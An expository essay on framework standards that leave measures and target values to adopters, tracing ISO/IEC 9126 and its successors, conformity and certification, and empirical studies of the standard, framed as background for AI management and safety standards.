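# Framework standards that leave measures and target values to each organisation: ISO/IEC 9126 and AI safety standards

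## What framework standards, measures, target values and audits are

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out requirements, definitions or methods for others to use. Some standards specify a number that a product has to reach. A framework standard fixes categories and procedures but leaves the measures, the target values or both to the organisation that adopts it. ISO/IEC 9126 was an international framework standard for software quality. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issued it in 1991, revised it between 2001 and 2004, and have since withdrawn it. It listed quality characteristics and ways to measure them, but developers had to decide which ones to use and what result was good enough.

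Many current standards for managing artificial intelligence (AI) and keeping it safe list the topics a company should cover and the steps it should take, but let the company set its own pass mark. This is reasonable because the software in a pacemaker and the software in a card game need very different degrees of reliability, and no committee can foresee every case. However, an outsider who hears that two companies follow the same standard may not know what the two have in common.

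### From a characteristic to a verdict

Suppose a public library buys an online catalogue from a software supplier. The library wants a good catalogue, but no one can test "good" directly, so reaching a yes or a no takes several steps. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026) contains the parts needed for one such series of steps, about speed. It is a draft of ISO/IEC 25023, the set of measures that replaced those in ISO/IEC 9126.

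At the top stands a characteristic, a broad kind of quality. The one that matters here is performance efficiency, which covers how fast a product works and how much computing power it uses up. Under it come subcharacteristics, and one of these is time behaviour: how quickly the product responds and how many jobs it gets through. Nobody can put a stopwatch to "time behaviour" either. For that the library needs an attribute, a property of the product that someone can measure, such as the time between a reader pressing "search" and the first results appearing. (Not every attribute yields a number. The programming language of a piece of software is an attribute too, and the result of measuring it is a category.)

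A measure is a defined way of assigning a number or category to an attribute. ISO/IEC 9126 has the word "metric" for the same thing. For the catalogue, the obvious measure is mean response time:

X = (A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ) / n

where Aᵢ is the time the product takes to respond to the i-th request and n is the number of responses measured. If five searches take 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 seconds, the mean is 0.46 seconds.

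The formula doesn't specify which computer to use, what time to test, how many other readers are online, which search words to enter, or exactly when to start the clock. These details belong to the measurement procedure, the written steps for taking the measure, which must be detailed enough for another person to repeat. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2017), a standard on how to organise measurement, separates the procedure from the measurement method, which describes the same operations in generic terms. "Time some searches and take the average" is a method. The procedure is what the tester does in practice, and it can change the result considerably. For example, five searches on an idle server early in the morning are weak evidence of search times on a busy afternoon. In the 2026 draft, ISO/IEC warn that performance figures fluctuate strongly with the load of data, the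 frequency of use and the number of connecting sites, and that 30 readings give a much more reliable result than 3.

The target value is the value of a measure that a product must meet for the buyer to accept it. The draft gives the example of a maximum acceptable response time of 0.5 seconds. The library compares the catalogue's 0.46 seconds with that maximum, and the catalogue passes.

The catalogue passes on that measure. Another measure in the draft, response time adequacy, is the proportion of responses that meet the requirement. One of the five searches took 0.7 seconds, which is over the half-second limit, so the proportion is 0.8. If the library had required 95 percent of searches to finish within that limit, the same readings would have led it to reject the catalogue. The draft also shows how easily a written formula can be wrong. To find the proportion of late responses, one would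 expect to divide the number of late responses by the number measured, as the matching formula for turnaround time does. The formula for response time divides instead by the "number of response time requirements". With one late search and one requirement, a tester who followed the formula as written would report 1 − 1/1 = 0, while one who followed its evident intention would report 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. This is probably a slip, and the text is still a draft.

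A threshold is a value or described condition that triggers a duty or a decision once crossed. The library's contract might oblige the supplier to send an engineer whenever the mean response time stays above two seconds for a week. This threshold does not affect whether the library accepted the catalogue in the first place. ISO/IEC/IEEE put thresholds and targets together under "decision criteria", which is reasonable for their purpose. But this hides a difference that matters a great deal in AI safety, which is that crossing a threshold that triggers a duty, unlike reaching a target value, is usually not good news.

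### Which links a standard can fix

A standard can fix any link of this chain and leave the others open. ISO/IEC's 2026 draft fixes the names of the characteristics and subcharacteristics, which come from a companion standard, and supplies formulas for the measures. It gives no ranges of values for grades of quality. ISO/IEC's reason is that the right values depend on the category of software, the users' needs and how important it is that the product works. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2016), the edition now in force, takes the same position, as did its *Software engineering* (2003), part of the earlier ISO/IEC 9126 series.

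The draft also leaves organisations some choice over the formulas. An organisation that claims conformity chooses which characteristics to evaluate. For each one, the draft recommends a baseline set of measures, which the organisation may adapt or leave out if it gives a justification. The organisation may also add its own measures.

The 2017 measurement standard leaves even more to each organisation. It describes how an organisation should decide what it needs to know, select measures, apply them and check whether the results are useful. It gives a few measures as examples but does not prescribe or recommend a set. A regulator could also set a common target value and leave the measurement procedure to each supplier, for example by requiring that no search take longer than half a second and letting suppliers work out how to time a search.

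The choice of target value can also change the result of a measure. Response time adequacy, for example, scores a product against whatever requirement the library and its supplier agreed on. If a second library's contract allows five seconds per search and its catalogue always takes three, the catalogue scores a perfect 1.0. The first library's catalogue answers in about half a second but scores 0.8. Both scores are correct because they are relative to different requirements.

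Something similar happens with the draft's safety measures. One of them divides the number of hazards that the product handled safely during a test by the number tested. A team that tests ten easy hazards scores 1.0 if its product handles them all, while a team that looks harder and tests a hundred scores 0.9 if its product handles ninety. ISO/IEC say in the draft that a measure's value depends on the quality and extent of the testing and should be interpreted accordingly, but readers who see only the score can't do this.

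### Standards for products, for measurement and for management

Standards also differ in what they cover. EVS's *Types of standards*, a list by the Estonian standards body, defines a product standard as one that specifies requirements a product or group of products must fulfil to be fit for its purpose. A testing standard covers test methods, sometimes along with sampling, statistics and the order of the tests. HZN's *Types of standards*, from the Croatian standards body, adds that a product standard may contain all of the necessary requirements or only some of them. A product standard for some kind of software therefore may or may not contain a pass mark.

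A management system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, not for what its products achieve. For the library's catalogue, a product standard might set the half-second limit, and a testing standard might specify how to time a search. A management system standard would require the supplier to set its own objectives for speed, make someone responsible for them, keep records and act when results fall short. The supplier could meet all of these requirements with an objective of five seconds.

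ISO's *What's the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* divides management system standards (MSS) into two types. Type A standards contain requirements, so an organisation can claim to meet them and seek a certificate. Type B standards contain only guidance, so nobody can certify an organisation against them. ISO lists its management system standard for AI as type A.

### Conformity, certification and accreditation

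Conformity is the fulfilment of the requirements written in a standard. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the official vocabulary of the field, does not define the word, but it defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements, and notes that these can be detailed or general. For example, a requirement can be "responses take at most half a second" or "the supplier monitors response times". An organisation can conform to either, so a reader of its certificate needs to know which requirement it met.

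In the same vocabulary, an audit is a process of obtaining information about something and evaluating objectively how far it fulfils the requirements. Those requirements must be set before the audit starts, and under a framework standard the audited organisation sets some of them itself when it writes its own target values.

ISO/IEC classify conformity checks by who does them. In a first-party check, the supplier checks its own product or pays a consultant to do so, and the resulting statement is called a declaration. In a second-party check, a customer or a regulator acting for consumers checks the product. Certification is a statement of conformity by a third party that is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest in the product. Accreditation is formal recognition that the third party is competent, impartial and consistent in this work. ISO does not certify anyone itself.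 It notes that accreditation is not compulsory and that a certification body without it may still be reputable.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025) sets special rules on who may certify AI management systems and how. Certification bodies may not sell advice on AI management to the clients they certify, or carry out those clients' internal audits. ISO/IEC define a management system as the connected parts of an organisation that establish policies and objectives, and the processes for achieving them, in providing, developing or using an AI system. A customer can learn something from the certificate about how a company runs its AI work, but not how any of its AI systems performed on a test. A company that wants a mark of conformity on an AI product needs a certification scheme for products.

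### Comparability and auditability

Comparability and auditability are easy to confuse. A reported result is comparable if it can be set beside another organisation's result and the two mean the same thing. It is auditable if an independent person with stated access can decide whether the claim is met, and another such person would reach the same decision.

The library in the earlier example times 200 searches with ten readers online and reports a mean of 0.46 seconds. A second library, in the next town, times 200 searches with five hundred readers online and reports a mean of 0.9 seconds. Both results are auditable, because the libraries keep complete logs and record every step, so any auditor can rerun the test and confirm the figures. But the results are not comparable, because the numbers of readers online were so different that nobody can tell from the two reports which catalogue is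 faster.

Suppose both libraries now run the same test script on identical machines, with the same simulated users, and again report 0.46 and 0.9. The figures now measure the same thing, so if they are accurate, the first catalogue is faster. The results are comparable, but outsiders cannot check them because both libraries have deleted the logs and allow no outside access to the system.

Organisations must agree on measures and procedures to make their results comparable, but a single organisation can make its own results auditable by keeping good records and giving auditors access. It can do so even if it sets its own target value, since an auditor can check a result of 0.46 seconds against a limit of five seconds as easily as against half a second. The check does not show whether five seconds is a sensible limit for a library catalogue.

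### Five cases of the design

The same chain of links runs through five documents or groups of documents:

- ISO/IEC 9126 is the withdrawn software quality standard, with two decades of use on record.
- ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, is the international management system standard for organisations that provide, develop or use AI.
- The AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
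- The draft European standards for the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, are meant to become harmonised standards: once the EU's Official Journal cites them, a company that follows them enjoys a presumption of conformity with the law they cover.
- Frontier safety frameworks are documents in which developers of the most capable AI models say which risks they test for and what they do when thresholds are reached. Each company writes its own.

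Framework standards differ in legal weight and in what they leave each organisation to decide, but people who adopt or read them tend to expect some uniformity from a shared text. Do organisations that share a framework but set their target values privately measure the same things in the same way, or do they share only the names of the categories?

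## What ISO/IEC 9126 fixed and what it left to each organisation

The design of ISO/IEC 9126 goes back to a problem the US Air Force had in the 1970s when it ordered large software systems from outside developers. It could specify what a system had to do, what it would cost and when it was due, and it could check all of this while the work went on. It had no comparable way to specify how good the software should be, and it found out how good the software was only after it started using it. *Factors in Software Quality* (McCall, Richards and Walters, 1977), a study that General Electric carried out for the Air Force, proposed a way for buyers to ask for a level of quality and measure whether they were getting it.

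### From McCall's model to the 1991 edition

McCall and colleagues arranged quality in three levels. Factors, at the top, are the qualities that matter to a buyer, such as portability. Each factor has criteria, the properties of the software that contribute to it, and each criterion has metrics. A "normalization function" would combine the metrics into a single rating for the factor. An Air Force office could write the rating it wanted into a contract and measure the early specifications and designs against it, long before anyone ran the finished system.

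The team did not arrive at general normalization functions. They tried the metrics on records from two Air Force systems and found significant correlations between some metrics and the factors they were meant to reflect. But two systems were too few, and neither had gone through everything that would test its quality, such as a move to another computing environment. The scores were also biased upwards, because the developers had already made their corrections before the team took its measurements. The team did think it practical for a manager to treat a low score as a reason to look at that module more closely.

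International work on a common model began in 1978, and drafting of ISO/IEC 9126 in 1985. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Software product quality* (2000), the final draft of what became Part 1 of the revised standard, recounts in its historical annex that the committee first tried and failed to put the known properties of software into a systematic order. The experts understood the same terms differently, and every structure they discussed was arbitrary. The committee then started again from a general definition of quality, which is roughly everything about a product that bears on its ability to satisfy stated and implied needs. It looked for at most six to eight characteristics that would cover the whole definition, overlap as little as possible and stay close to established terms, and it settled on six.

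The 1991 edition contained those six characteristics, some guidelines for using them and little else. ISO/IEC state in its scope that the standard "does not provide subcharacteristics and metrics, and method for measurement, rating, and assessment". An annex proposed some subcharacteristics, but for information only.

The committee left out the measures because the state of the art did not yet permit a standard for them, and waiting would have delayed publication substantially. The pass marks were missing for a different reason, given in CST's *Standards work related to evaluation*, an unfinished draft by EAGLES, a European group working out how to evaluate language software such as spelling checkers. According to the draft's account of the 1991 guidelines, quality refers to given needs, so there can be no general rule about when a score is satisfactory. Better research might one day produce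 measures that everybody accepts, but if the guidelines are right, it would not produce a common pass mark, because users would still need different things.

Where no suitable metric existed and nobody could develop one, the 1991 guidelines allowed verbal descriptions or a "rule of thumb". EAGLES liked this openness because it believed that no single technique could suit every language product in every setting. It also wanted a common way of thinking about evaluation, which the standard more or less offered.

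### The four parts of 2001 to 2004

The revision started in 1994, when ISO/IEC 9126 no longer fitted with other standards being prepared on evaluating software products (King, 2001). ISO/IEC kept the quality model and the measures in ISO/IEC 9126 and moved the evaluation process to a companion series, ISO/IEC 14598.

The new ISO/IEC 9126 had four parts. Al Qutaish, in a thesis on how ISO standards measure software, points out that only Part 1, the quality model (2001), was an International Standard. Part 2 on external metrics (2003), Part 3 on internal metrics (2003) and Part 4 on quality in use metrics (2004) were technical reports, which have a lower status.

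Part 1 kept the six characteristics and made the subcharacteristics an official part of the text. ISO/IEC's *Software engineering — Product quality* (2001), the published version, has the following model:

| Characteristic | What it covers | Subcharacteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the software provides the functions that people need | Suitability, accuracy, interoperability, security |
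| Reliability | Whether it maintains a specified level of performance | Maturity, fault tolerance, recoverability |
| Usability | Whether people can understand, learn and operate it, and find it attractive | Understandability, learnability, operability, attractiveness |
| Efficiency | How well it performs for the resources it uses | Time behaviour, resource utilisation |
| Maintainability | How well people can modify it | Analysability, changeability, stability, testability |
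| Portability | How well it transfers to another environment | Adaptability, installability, co-existence, replaceability |

Each characteristic also has a compliance subcharacteristic, which covers adherence to relevant standards, conventions or laws. That makes 27 subcharacteristics in all.

The standard's definitions reduced the confusion that the committee had started from. A firm that wrote "maturity" in a specification now meant the software's ability to avoid failures caused by its own faults. Availability, the ability to be working at a given moment, is not on the list because ISO/IEC treat it as a combination of the three reliability subcharacteristics: how often the software fails, how well it copes with faults and how quickly it recovers.

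But many of the definitions leave the required level open. Fault tolerance is the capability to maintain "a specified level of performance" when something goes wrong, and time behaviour means "appropriate" response times. Each organisation has to decide which level to specify and which response times are appropriate, so two firms can agree on the exact wording of a definition and still have quite different products in mind.

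### Three views of quality

The revised Part 1 defines three kinds of quality. Evaluators assess internal quality without running the software, for example by reading its specification or source code. They assess external quality from the software's behaviour when it runs, typically in a test with simulated data. Quality in use is quality from the user's point of view, meaning whether particular users reach their goals in their own setting. It has its own four characteristics: effectiveness, productivity, safety and satisfaction.

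For the library catalogue, an evaluator could look at speed from all three. A developer who cannot yet run the catalogue can study the code and count the steps a search will go through. Once it runs, a tester can time the searches. After the library has installed it, someone can watch readers and record how long they take to find a book, which also depends on the screen layout and how well the readers type.

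ISO/IEC expect internal quality to influence external quality, and external quality to influence quality in use. Meeting the criteria at one level is usually not enough to meet those at the next, so an evaluation normally needs measures at all three. Annex A of the final draft describes the correlation between internal attributes and external measures as "never perfect". How much a given internal attribute matters depends on the context of use, and people learn it by experience.

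Safety appears only under quality in use, because ISO/IEC regards it as a property of a whole system and not of software alone. Its definition also leaves a major point open, since it requires software to keep the risks of harm to people, a business or the environment at "acceptable levels" without specifying those levels.

The evaluator also has to decide where the system ends. ISO/IEC give the example of an aircraft with computer-based flight control. If the users are the passengers, the system they depend on includes the flight crew. If the users are the crew, it consists only of the airframe and the flight control system. This choice affects which failures count, so two evaluators could report different numbers of failures for the same flights. System reliability takes into account failures from every cause, including human error, while the reliability of the software product takes into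 account only failures caused by faults in the software.

### A catalogue of measures without pass marks

Part 1 stops at the subcharacteristics. The other three parts give examples of measures. Part 2, *Software engineering — Product quality* (ISO/IEC, 2003), contains a basic set for each subcharacteristic, and users may select from these measures, modify them or define their own. The list in Part 3 is not exhaustive either (ISO/IEC, 2003).

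Part 2 states in its scope that it "does not assign ranges of values of these metrics to rated levels". A rated level is a grade such as "satisfactory". The same sentence is in the scope of Part 3, which BSI, the British standards body, reproduces. A firm could learn from the catalogue how to calculate the average time between failures, but not how many hours would earn a grade of "satisfactory".

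ISO/IEC's stated reason for leaving target values to each organisation is that the right values depend on the category of the software, its users' needs and its integrity level, which is broadly a grade for how much depends on the software working properly. They still give this reason for the successor measures. It is a good argument as far as it goes, since a pacemaker and a card game need different values.

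This reason does not cover every attribute, as ISO/IEC concede in the next sentence. Some attributes may have a desirable range that depends on generic factors, such as human cognition, rather than on specific users. People's eyesight and short-term memory do not differ much from one company's customers to another's, so a common limit on, say, the number of items a person must remember between two screens seems possible. If the right value also depends on the category and integrity level of the software, a committee could in principle publish one value for each category and level, and leave only the users' needs to each firm. That would have been a great deal of work, and the committee may well have doubted that it could get agreement.

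ISO/IEC issued Part 2 as a "prospective standard for provisional application", to gather experience of its use, and warned readers not to regard it as an International Standard. The plan was to review it within three years and then extend it, convert it into a standard or withdraw it. It never became a standard under its own number. ISO/IEC (2016) replaced Parts 2 and 3 with ISO/IEC 25023, which belongs to a successor series. ISO/IEC's *Software engineering — Software product Quality Requirements and Evaluation (SQuaRE)* (2005) had introduced that series after inconsistencies arose between the 9126 and 14598 series.

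### What an adopter had to do to conform

The rules on conformity take up two sentences of Part 1. Part 2 has none of its own.

The first sentence of the clause applies to any quality requirement, specification or evaluation of a software product. Only a document or an evaluation can therefore conform. The clause sets no condition that a product or a company could meet, so the claim "our software conforms to ISO/IEC 9126" has, strictly speaking, no content.

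To conform, an organisation can either use the standard's characteristics and subcharacteristics, giving reasons for any it leaves out, or describe its own categories and map them to the standard's. A bank that sorts quality into "trust", "speed" and "ease of change" could map trust to reliability and security, speed to time behaviour, and ease of change to maintainability. The standard allows the second option because ISO/IEC accept that other ways of dividing up quality may be more appropriate in some circumstances. If the mapping is careful, a reader can still find where the bank deals with fault tolerance, for example.

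However, the clause doesn't limit how much an adopter may leave out, and it contains no test for the adopter's reasons. An adopter could sensibly exclude portability because its product runs on only one machine, but running out of time would also count as a reason. The clause also sets no standard for how good a mapping has to be.

The second sentence applies to specifications and requirements that contain metrics used for comparison. They must state whether the metrics have the properties listed in Annex A.4, which the standard presents as the conditions for a reliable comparison. This requirement is weak, because a specification that states that its metrics have none of these properties still meets it. The sentence does not apply to a specification without metrics, which can therefore conform provided that it deals with the categories.

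This duty to disclose can be useful. A supplier who has to write "these measures are not reproducible" in a specification may prefer to improve them, and a buyer who reads the admission knows to be careful. But the duty requires only disclosure, so it works only if somebody reads what is disclosed and cares about it.

### How ISO/IEC 14598 had evaluators set the levels

If Part 1 stopped at the categories and the other parts gave no pass marks, somebody else had to supply them. That was the business of the companion series. In ISO/IEC 14598-1, from 1999, ISO/IEC lay out the process as a sequence:

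1. Establish the purpose of the evaluation, the type of product and the quality model.
2. Select the metrics, establish rating levels for them and establish criteria for the overall assessment.
3. Produce an evaluation plan.
4. Take the measures, compare them with the criteria and assess the results.

A rating level is a point on an ordered scale that divides up the possible results of a measure. Part 1 of ISO/IEC 9126 mentions a scale with two categories, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and one with four: exceeds requirements, target, minimally acceptable and unacceptable. An evaluator might decide that fewer than 100 hours between failures is unacceptable, that 100 to 199 is minimally acceptable, that 200 to 499 is on target and that anything above exceeds requirements. These numbers are invented, and an evaluator following the standard would also have to choose their own because it doesn't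 supply them.

The evaluator sets the levels before taking any measurements because, as the CST draft explains, evaluators who see the results first can easily change their minds about what is acceptable. If the target is written down before the test, an outsider can hold the evaluator to it, even if the outsider would have picked another number.

The assessment criteria also leave open how to combine several ratings into one verdict. CST mention weighted averages and decision tables. If a product gets 4 out of 4 for usability, 4 for efficiency and 1 for reliability, its average with equal weights is 3, which would be on target on the four-step scale. With a decision table that treats reliability as critical, the product fails whatever its other ratings. So two evaluators could agree on every measure, result and rating level and still disagree about whether to accept the product.

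The series covers evaluations by developers, buyers and independent evaluators. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Software product evaluation* (1998), the part for independent evaluators, applies when several parties need to understand, accept and trust the results. Those who wanted an outside check could therefore have one. But the conformity rule in the first part of the series covers only the process and the quality model. An evaluator can conform with strict or lenient rating levels, as long as they are set at the right step in the process.

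### When a measure is fit for comparison

Annex A.4 is the nearest that ISO/IEC 9126 comes to a rule about the quality of measurement itself. In the final draft, ISO/IEC state that reliable comparisons are possible only with rigorous metrics, and this applies both to comparisons between products and to comparisons with "criterion values", which include target values. An ordinary acceptance test, in which a firm holds a product against its own limit, is thus a comparison as well. The annex lists what such a measure should be:

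- **Objective.** There is a written and agreed procedure for assigning the number or category to the attribute.
- **Empirical.** The data come from observation or from a questionnaire that is valid by the standards of psychological testing.
- **On a valid scale.** The items behind the data have equal or known value, and the evaluator weights the items of a checklist if necessary.
- **Reproducible.** Different people who measure the same product on different occasions get the same result, within appropriate tolerances.

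The demand for a valid scale is the least obvious of these. A ten-item checklist on recoverability might count "restores all data after a crash" as much as "the manual has a chapter on crashes". A product could then score nine out of ten and still lose everything its users had typed. Weighting the items would help, if someone could justify the weights. The averaged ratings above have the same problem. ISO/IEC defines rating levels as an ordinal scale, which gives only an order, but an average treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4.

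ISO/IEC also say that the procedure should measure the characteristic it is meant to measure, accurately enough for the purpose, and that evaluators should allow for errors by tools and people. Internal measures should also have predictive validity, which means they should correlate with some external measure that people care about. For instance, if a firm counts faults in its code, the products with fewer faults should on the whole fail less often.

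Most of this is sound, and a measure that met all of it would be largely auditable. But the annex considers each measure separately. It doesn't specify who must agree on the "written and agreed procedure", so a firm can write one and agree on it with its own customer, while a competitor does the same with a different procedure. Both measures can be objective and reproducible without being comparable with each other. The annex also only recommends the four properties, using the word "should", and its binding requirement is again to report whether the measures have them.

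### Two firms and one product

Two specifications can both conform to ISO/IEC 9126 and still differ widely. For example, two firms thinking of buying the same software product might each write a specification under the standard that includes a reliability requirement.

The first firm measures faults, which ISO/IEC defines as incorrect steps, processes or data definitions in a program. The firm has reviewers read the code, counts the faults they find and accepts at most 0.5 per thousand lines. This is an internal measure because nobody has to run the program.

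The second firm uses an external measure, the average time between failures. A failure is an occasion when the running product stops doing what it should or does it outside the agreed limits. The firm runs the product in a trial, divides the hours of operation by the number of failures, and requires a result of at least 200 hours.

The reviewers find 40 faults in the product's 100,000 lines of code, or 0.4 per thousand lines. The product fails six times in a 900-hour trial, or once every 150 hours. The first firm accepts it and the second rejects it.

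Neither firm has made a mistake, because a fault causes a failure only when someone uses the part of the program that contains it. A single fault in the login routine could have caused all six failures, and the other 39 faults could be in functions that hardly anyone uses. A second product might have 0.8 faults per thousand lines, nearly all in rarely used functions, and run for 400 hours between failures. The first firm would reject that product and the second would accept it.

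Both specifications conform because each uses the standard's categories, gives reasons for the characteristics it leaves out and states whether its measures have the properties in Annex A.4. The annex includes both approaches, counting failures during a trial and inspecting the specifications and source code, as ways to measure reliability, though its example of inspection is for fault tolerance. The first firm can fairly be criticised for ignoring ISO/IEC's advice to measure at all three levels, and for using a fault count that has not predicted failures very well here. But both criticisms rest on guidance that a specification does not have to follow to conform.

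The firms could reach different verdicts even if they used the same measure. If the first firm switched to hours between failures and set its minimum at 100, it would still accept the product that the second firm rejects. ISO/IEC 9126 let each organisation choose the measure and, separately, the target value.

The measurement procedure is a third choice left to each firm. Al Qutaish notes that there are many ways to count a program's lines, with or without comments, blank lines or declarations. Suppose that 30,000 of the product's 100,000 lines are comments or blank. If the first firm leaves them out, the same 40 faults come to about 0.57 per thousand lines, and the product now fails the firm's limit of 0.5. Either way of counting can satisfy Annex A.4, as long as the firm writes it down and different people can repeat it.

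A reader with both specifications could tell in a few minutes whether the firms disagreed about the product or had required different things of it. The two verdicts and the assurance that both firms had followed ISO/IEC 9126 would not be enough to tell. The standard did not prevent firms from choosing the same measures, and the catalogue in Parts 2 and 3 might have led them to do so in practice, if its measures were clear enough for people to apply consistently.

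## What happened when people measured software with ISO/IEC 9126

ISO/IEC intended the standard for designs and other unfinished products as well as running software. Al-Kilidar, Cox and Kitchenham (2005) tested this incidentally in *The use and usefulness of the ISO/IEC 9126 quality standard*, when they needed to assess the quality of designs for an experiment with 158 final-year computer science and engineering students. Both the students and the researchers found that the standard was ambiguous, that its list of quality characteristics was incomplete and that the properties it measured overlapped. The researchers concluded that it was unsuitable for measuring the quality of designs, and that this cast serious doubt on the validity of the whole standard.

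A student exercise is a fair test of whether a standard is clear enough to use. International standards are written for people who have never met the committee, and readers with several years of training should be able to work out what a characteristic covers. The researchers had the same trouble, so the students' inexperience can't be the whole explanation. But the exercise is weaker evidence about professionals, who often know the product and have a contract or house rules to settle unclear points. It is also weak evidence about finished software, because it covered designs, which can't be run to obtain external measures such as the time between failures. This evidence alone is therefore not enough to judge the whole standard.

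### Eighty counts behind the formulas

Better evidence about the measures came from *Identification and analysis of attributes and base measures within ISO 9126* (Desharnais, Abran and Suryn, 2011), which broke down the formulas in Parts 2 to 4. Desharnais and Suryn were helping to replace the measures, Desharnais as an editor in the successor series and Suryn as international secretary of the subcommittee responsible for it.

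Most of the measures in the catalogue are derived measures, which are formulas that combine simpler measures called base measures. The average time between failures, for example, combines a number of hours with a number of failures. Each base measure should capture a single attribute. Desharnais and colleagues counted more than 250 derived measures and traced them back to 80 base measures. ISO/IEC had written out every formula, but for most of the base measures it had not defined precisely what to count or described how to count it.

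For 31 of the attributes, the study checked whether other standards from ISO or from the engineering association IEEE provided a definition, a general method of measurement and an operational procedure. Nineteen attributes had no agreed definition, ten had only a definition, one had a definition and a method, and only one had an operational procedure.

That one was "function", which appears in 38 derived measures, more than any other attribute. Its procedure comes from five separate standards for measuring the functional size of software. ISO/IEC 9126 never defines the word precisely, so a result can depend heavily on how the tester interprets it. Suppose the library's contract lists searching by author, by title and by subject, reserving a book and renewing a loan, and the supplier has not finished the search by subject. A simple measure of completeness is 1 − A/B, where A is the number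 of missing functions and B the number specified. A tester who counts five functions finds one missing and reports 0.8. Another counts three functions (searching, reserving and renewing), marks searching as missing because part of it doesn't work, and reports 0.67. A third counts the same three, decides searching mostly works, and reports 1.0.

Whether a product is accepted can depend on how "failure" is defined. Desharnais and colleagues found four definitions of the word in ISO and IEEE standards. In one, a failure is the end of a unit's ability to perform a required function. Another also includes performing the function outside previously specified limits. The product in the earlier example failed six times in 900 hours, or once every 150 hours, and the second firm, which required an average of at least 200 hours between failures, rejected it. Suppose two of those failures were crashes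 and the other four were responses that came later than agreed. Under the narrower definition, only the crashes count, the average rises to 450 hours, and the firm accepts the product. Even with one definition, "number of failures" sometimes means the failures testers detected and sometimes those developers resolved.

"Task" is more ambiguous, with six meanings across ISO standards and one widely used guide to project management. One meaning is a unit of work for an operating system, and another is the activities a person must carry out to achieve a goal. "Duration" is clearer because the second is a well-defined unit of time, but a tester still has to know when to start timing.

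Five of the 80 attributes that needed defining (function, duration, task, case and failure) go into 109 of the derived measures, or 43 percent, and the 20 most common would cover 71 percent. Desharnais and colleagues therefore proposed defining the most common ones first. They did not think the editors could define all 80 within two or three years, and planned to offer parts of the work as master's thesis topics at universities in Montreal, Ankara and Istanbul.

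This analysis of documents shows that testers had a lot of room to diverge, but not how far their results would have differed in practice, since nobody in the study measured the same product twice. Definitions would not have solved everything either. *Measurement and quantification are not the same* (Abran, Desharnais and Cuadrado-Gallego, 2012) distinguishes measurement from quantification, which puts numbers on a judgement about a mixture of attributes without considering which arithmetic the scales allow. The averages of rating levels in the previous section would have this problem even if every count behind them were perfect.

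### Whether people agree on the categories

The upper levels of the model did better. In *Using the ISO/IEC 9126 product quality model to classify defects*, Vetrò, Zazworka and colleagues (2012) asked six people to decide which quality characteristics and subcharacteristics each of 78 defects had harmed. The defects came from a web application of about 35,000 lines, written by a company with some 40 employees. Three of the participants were master's students and three were software engineers with 10 to 20 years of experience. The engineers also co-authored the study but took no part in preparing it. Each person sorted 52 defects, so four people saw each one.

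The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by guessing:

K = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the proportion of cases on which the two people agree and Pₑ is the proportion expected by chance. If they agree on 70 percent of the defects and would have agreed on 50 percent by guessing, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because a defect can harm several characteristics at once, the researchers gave partial credit. If one person chose functionality and usability and the other chose functionality and reliability, they shared one of the three characteristics named and got a third of a point.

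Each group had three pairs of people, and the table gives the lowest and highest weighted kappa among them:

| Group and instructions | Six characteristics | Subcharacteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Students, basic instructions | 0.32 to 0.55 | 0.24 to 0.36 |
| Students, extended instructions | 0.21 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.23 |
| Engineers, basic instructions | 0.34 to 0.51 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| Engineers, extended instructions | 0.28 to 0.35 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

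Vetrò and colleagues call the model reasonably reliable for sorting defects, and recommend the six characteristics but advise care with the subcharacteristics. "Reasonably" seems a little generous, because eight of the twelve kappa values for the characteristics are below 0.4, and a common scale labels values between 0.21 and 0.40 only "fair". However, the task was hard because the raters did not know the product, and all six said they would have paid for more information on the defects. The researchers think the developers who had reported and fixed the defects would have agreed more often, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

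The raters also met afterwards to discuss their disagreements, and the number of defects on which they disagreed completely fell from nine to one. This is encouraging for a team that uses the categories internally, but two firms that apply the standard separately don't meet to resolve their differences.

Experience made no difference to agreement on the six characteristics, but the engineers agreed with each other more than the students did on the subcharacteristics. Both groups had difficulty with some of the boundaries between subcharacteristics. The most common conflicts were between suitability and accuracy and between suitability and operability, and merging these subcharacteristics would have raised raw agreement by 18 percent. This fits the complaint about overlap from the exercise with 158 students.

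More detailed guidance did not improve agreement. After a trial run, one of the researchers had written extended instructions, for example that a crash always affects reliability. When participants used them, agreement on the characteristics fell in five of the six pairs and agreement on the subcharacteristics fell in all six, though only the drop for subcharacteristics was statistically significant at the usual level. Every participant said the extra text was, overall, not very useful. The extended instructions always came second and with different defects, which may have contributed to the drops, so the results are only weak evidence that a longer standard isn't necessarily clearer.

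The experiment has two limits that matter more than the size of its kappas. Both groups chose functionality for nearly four out of five defects, followed by usability and reliability, and hardly ever chose the other three characteristics, so the experiment provides little evidence of whether people agree on what belongs under efficiency, maintainability or portability. It also tested how people classify defects, not how they measure software, and two testers can agree that a crash is a reliability problem but still count failures differently.

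In an exploratory survey reported in *Measuring software product quality*, Jung, Kim and Chung (2004) asked users of a packaged software product how satisfied they were with its quality. They examined whether the standard's grouping of attributes was correct and reliable for measuring that satisfaction, and offered an improved grouping as guidance for revising the standard. Both studies thus support keeping a common list of categories, with some of the boundaries between them redrawn.

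### What adopters had to add

People who wanted to use the standard in a project had to do a good deal of work on it first. Botella, Burgués and colleagues, in *ISO/IEC 9126 in practice*, report on nearly a dozen academic and industrial projects, most of which involved choosing ready-made software. They liked the standard enough to keep using it, but had to settle several points that it left unclear:

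- They allowed subcharacteristics to contain further subcharacteristics, and attributes to belong to more than one of them.
- They decided that nobody should measure a characteristic directly, and that subcharacteristics could have only subjective measures.
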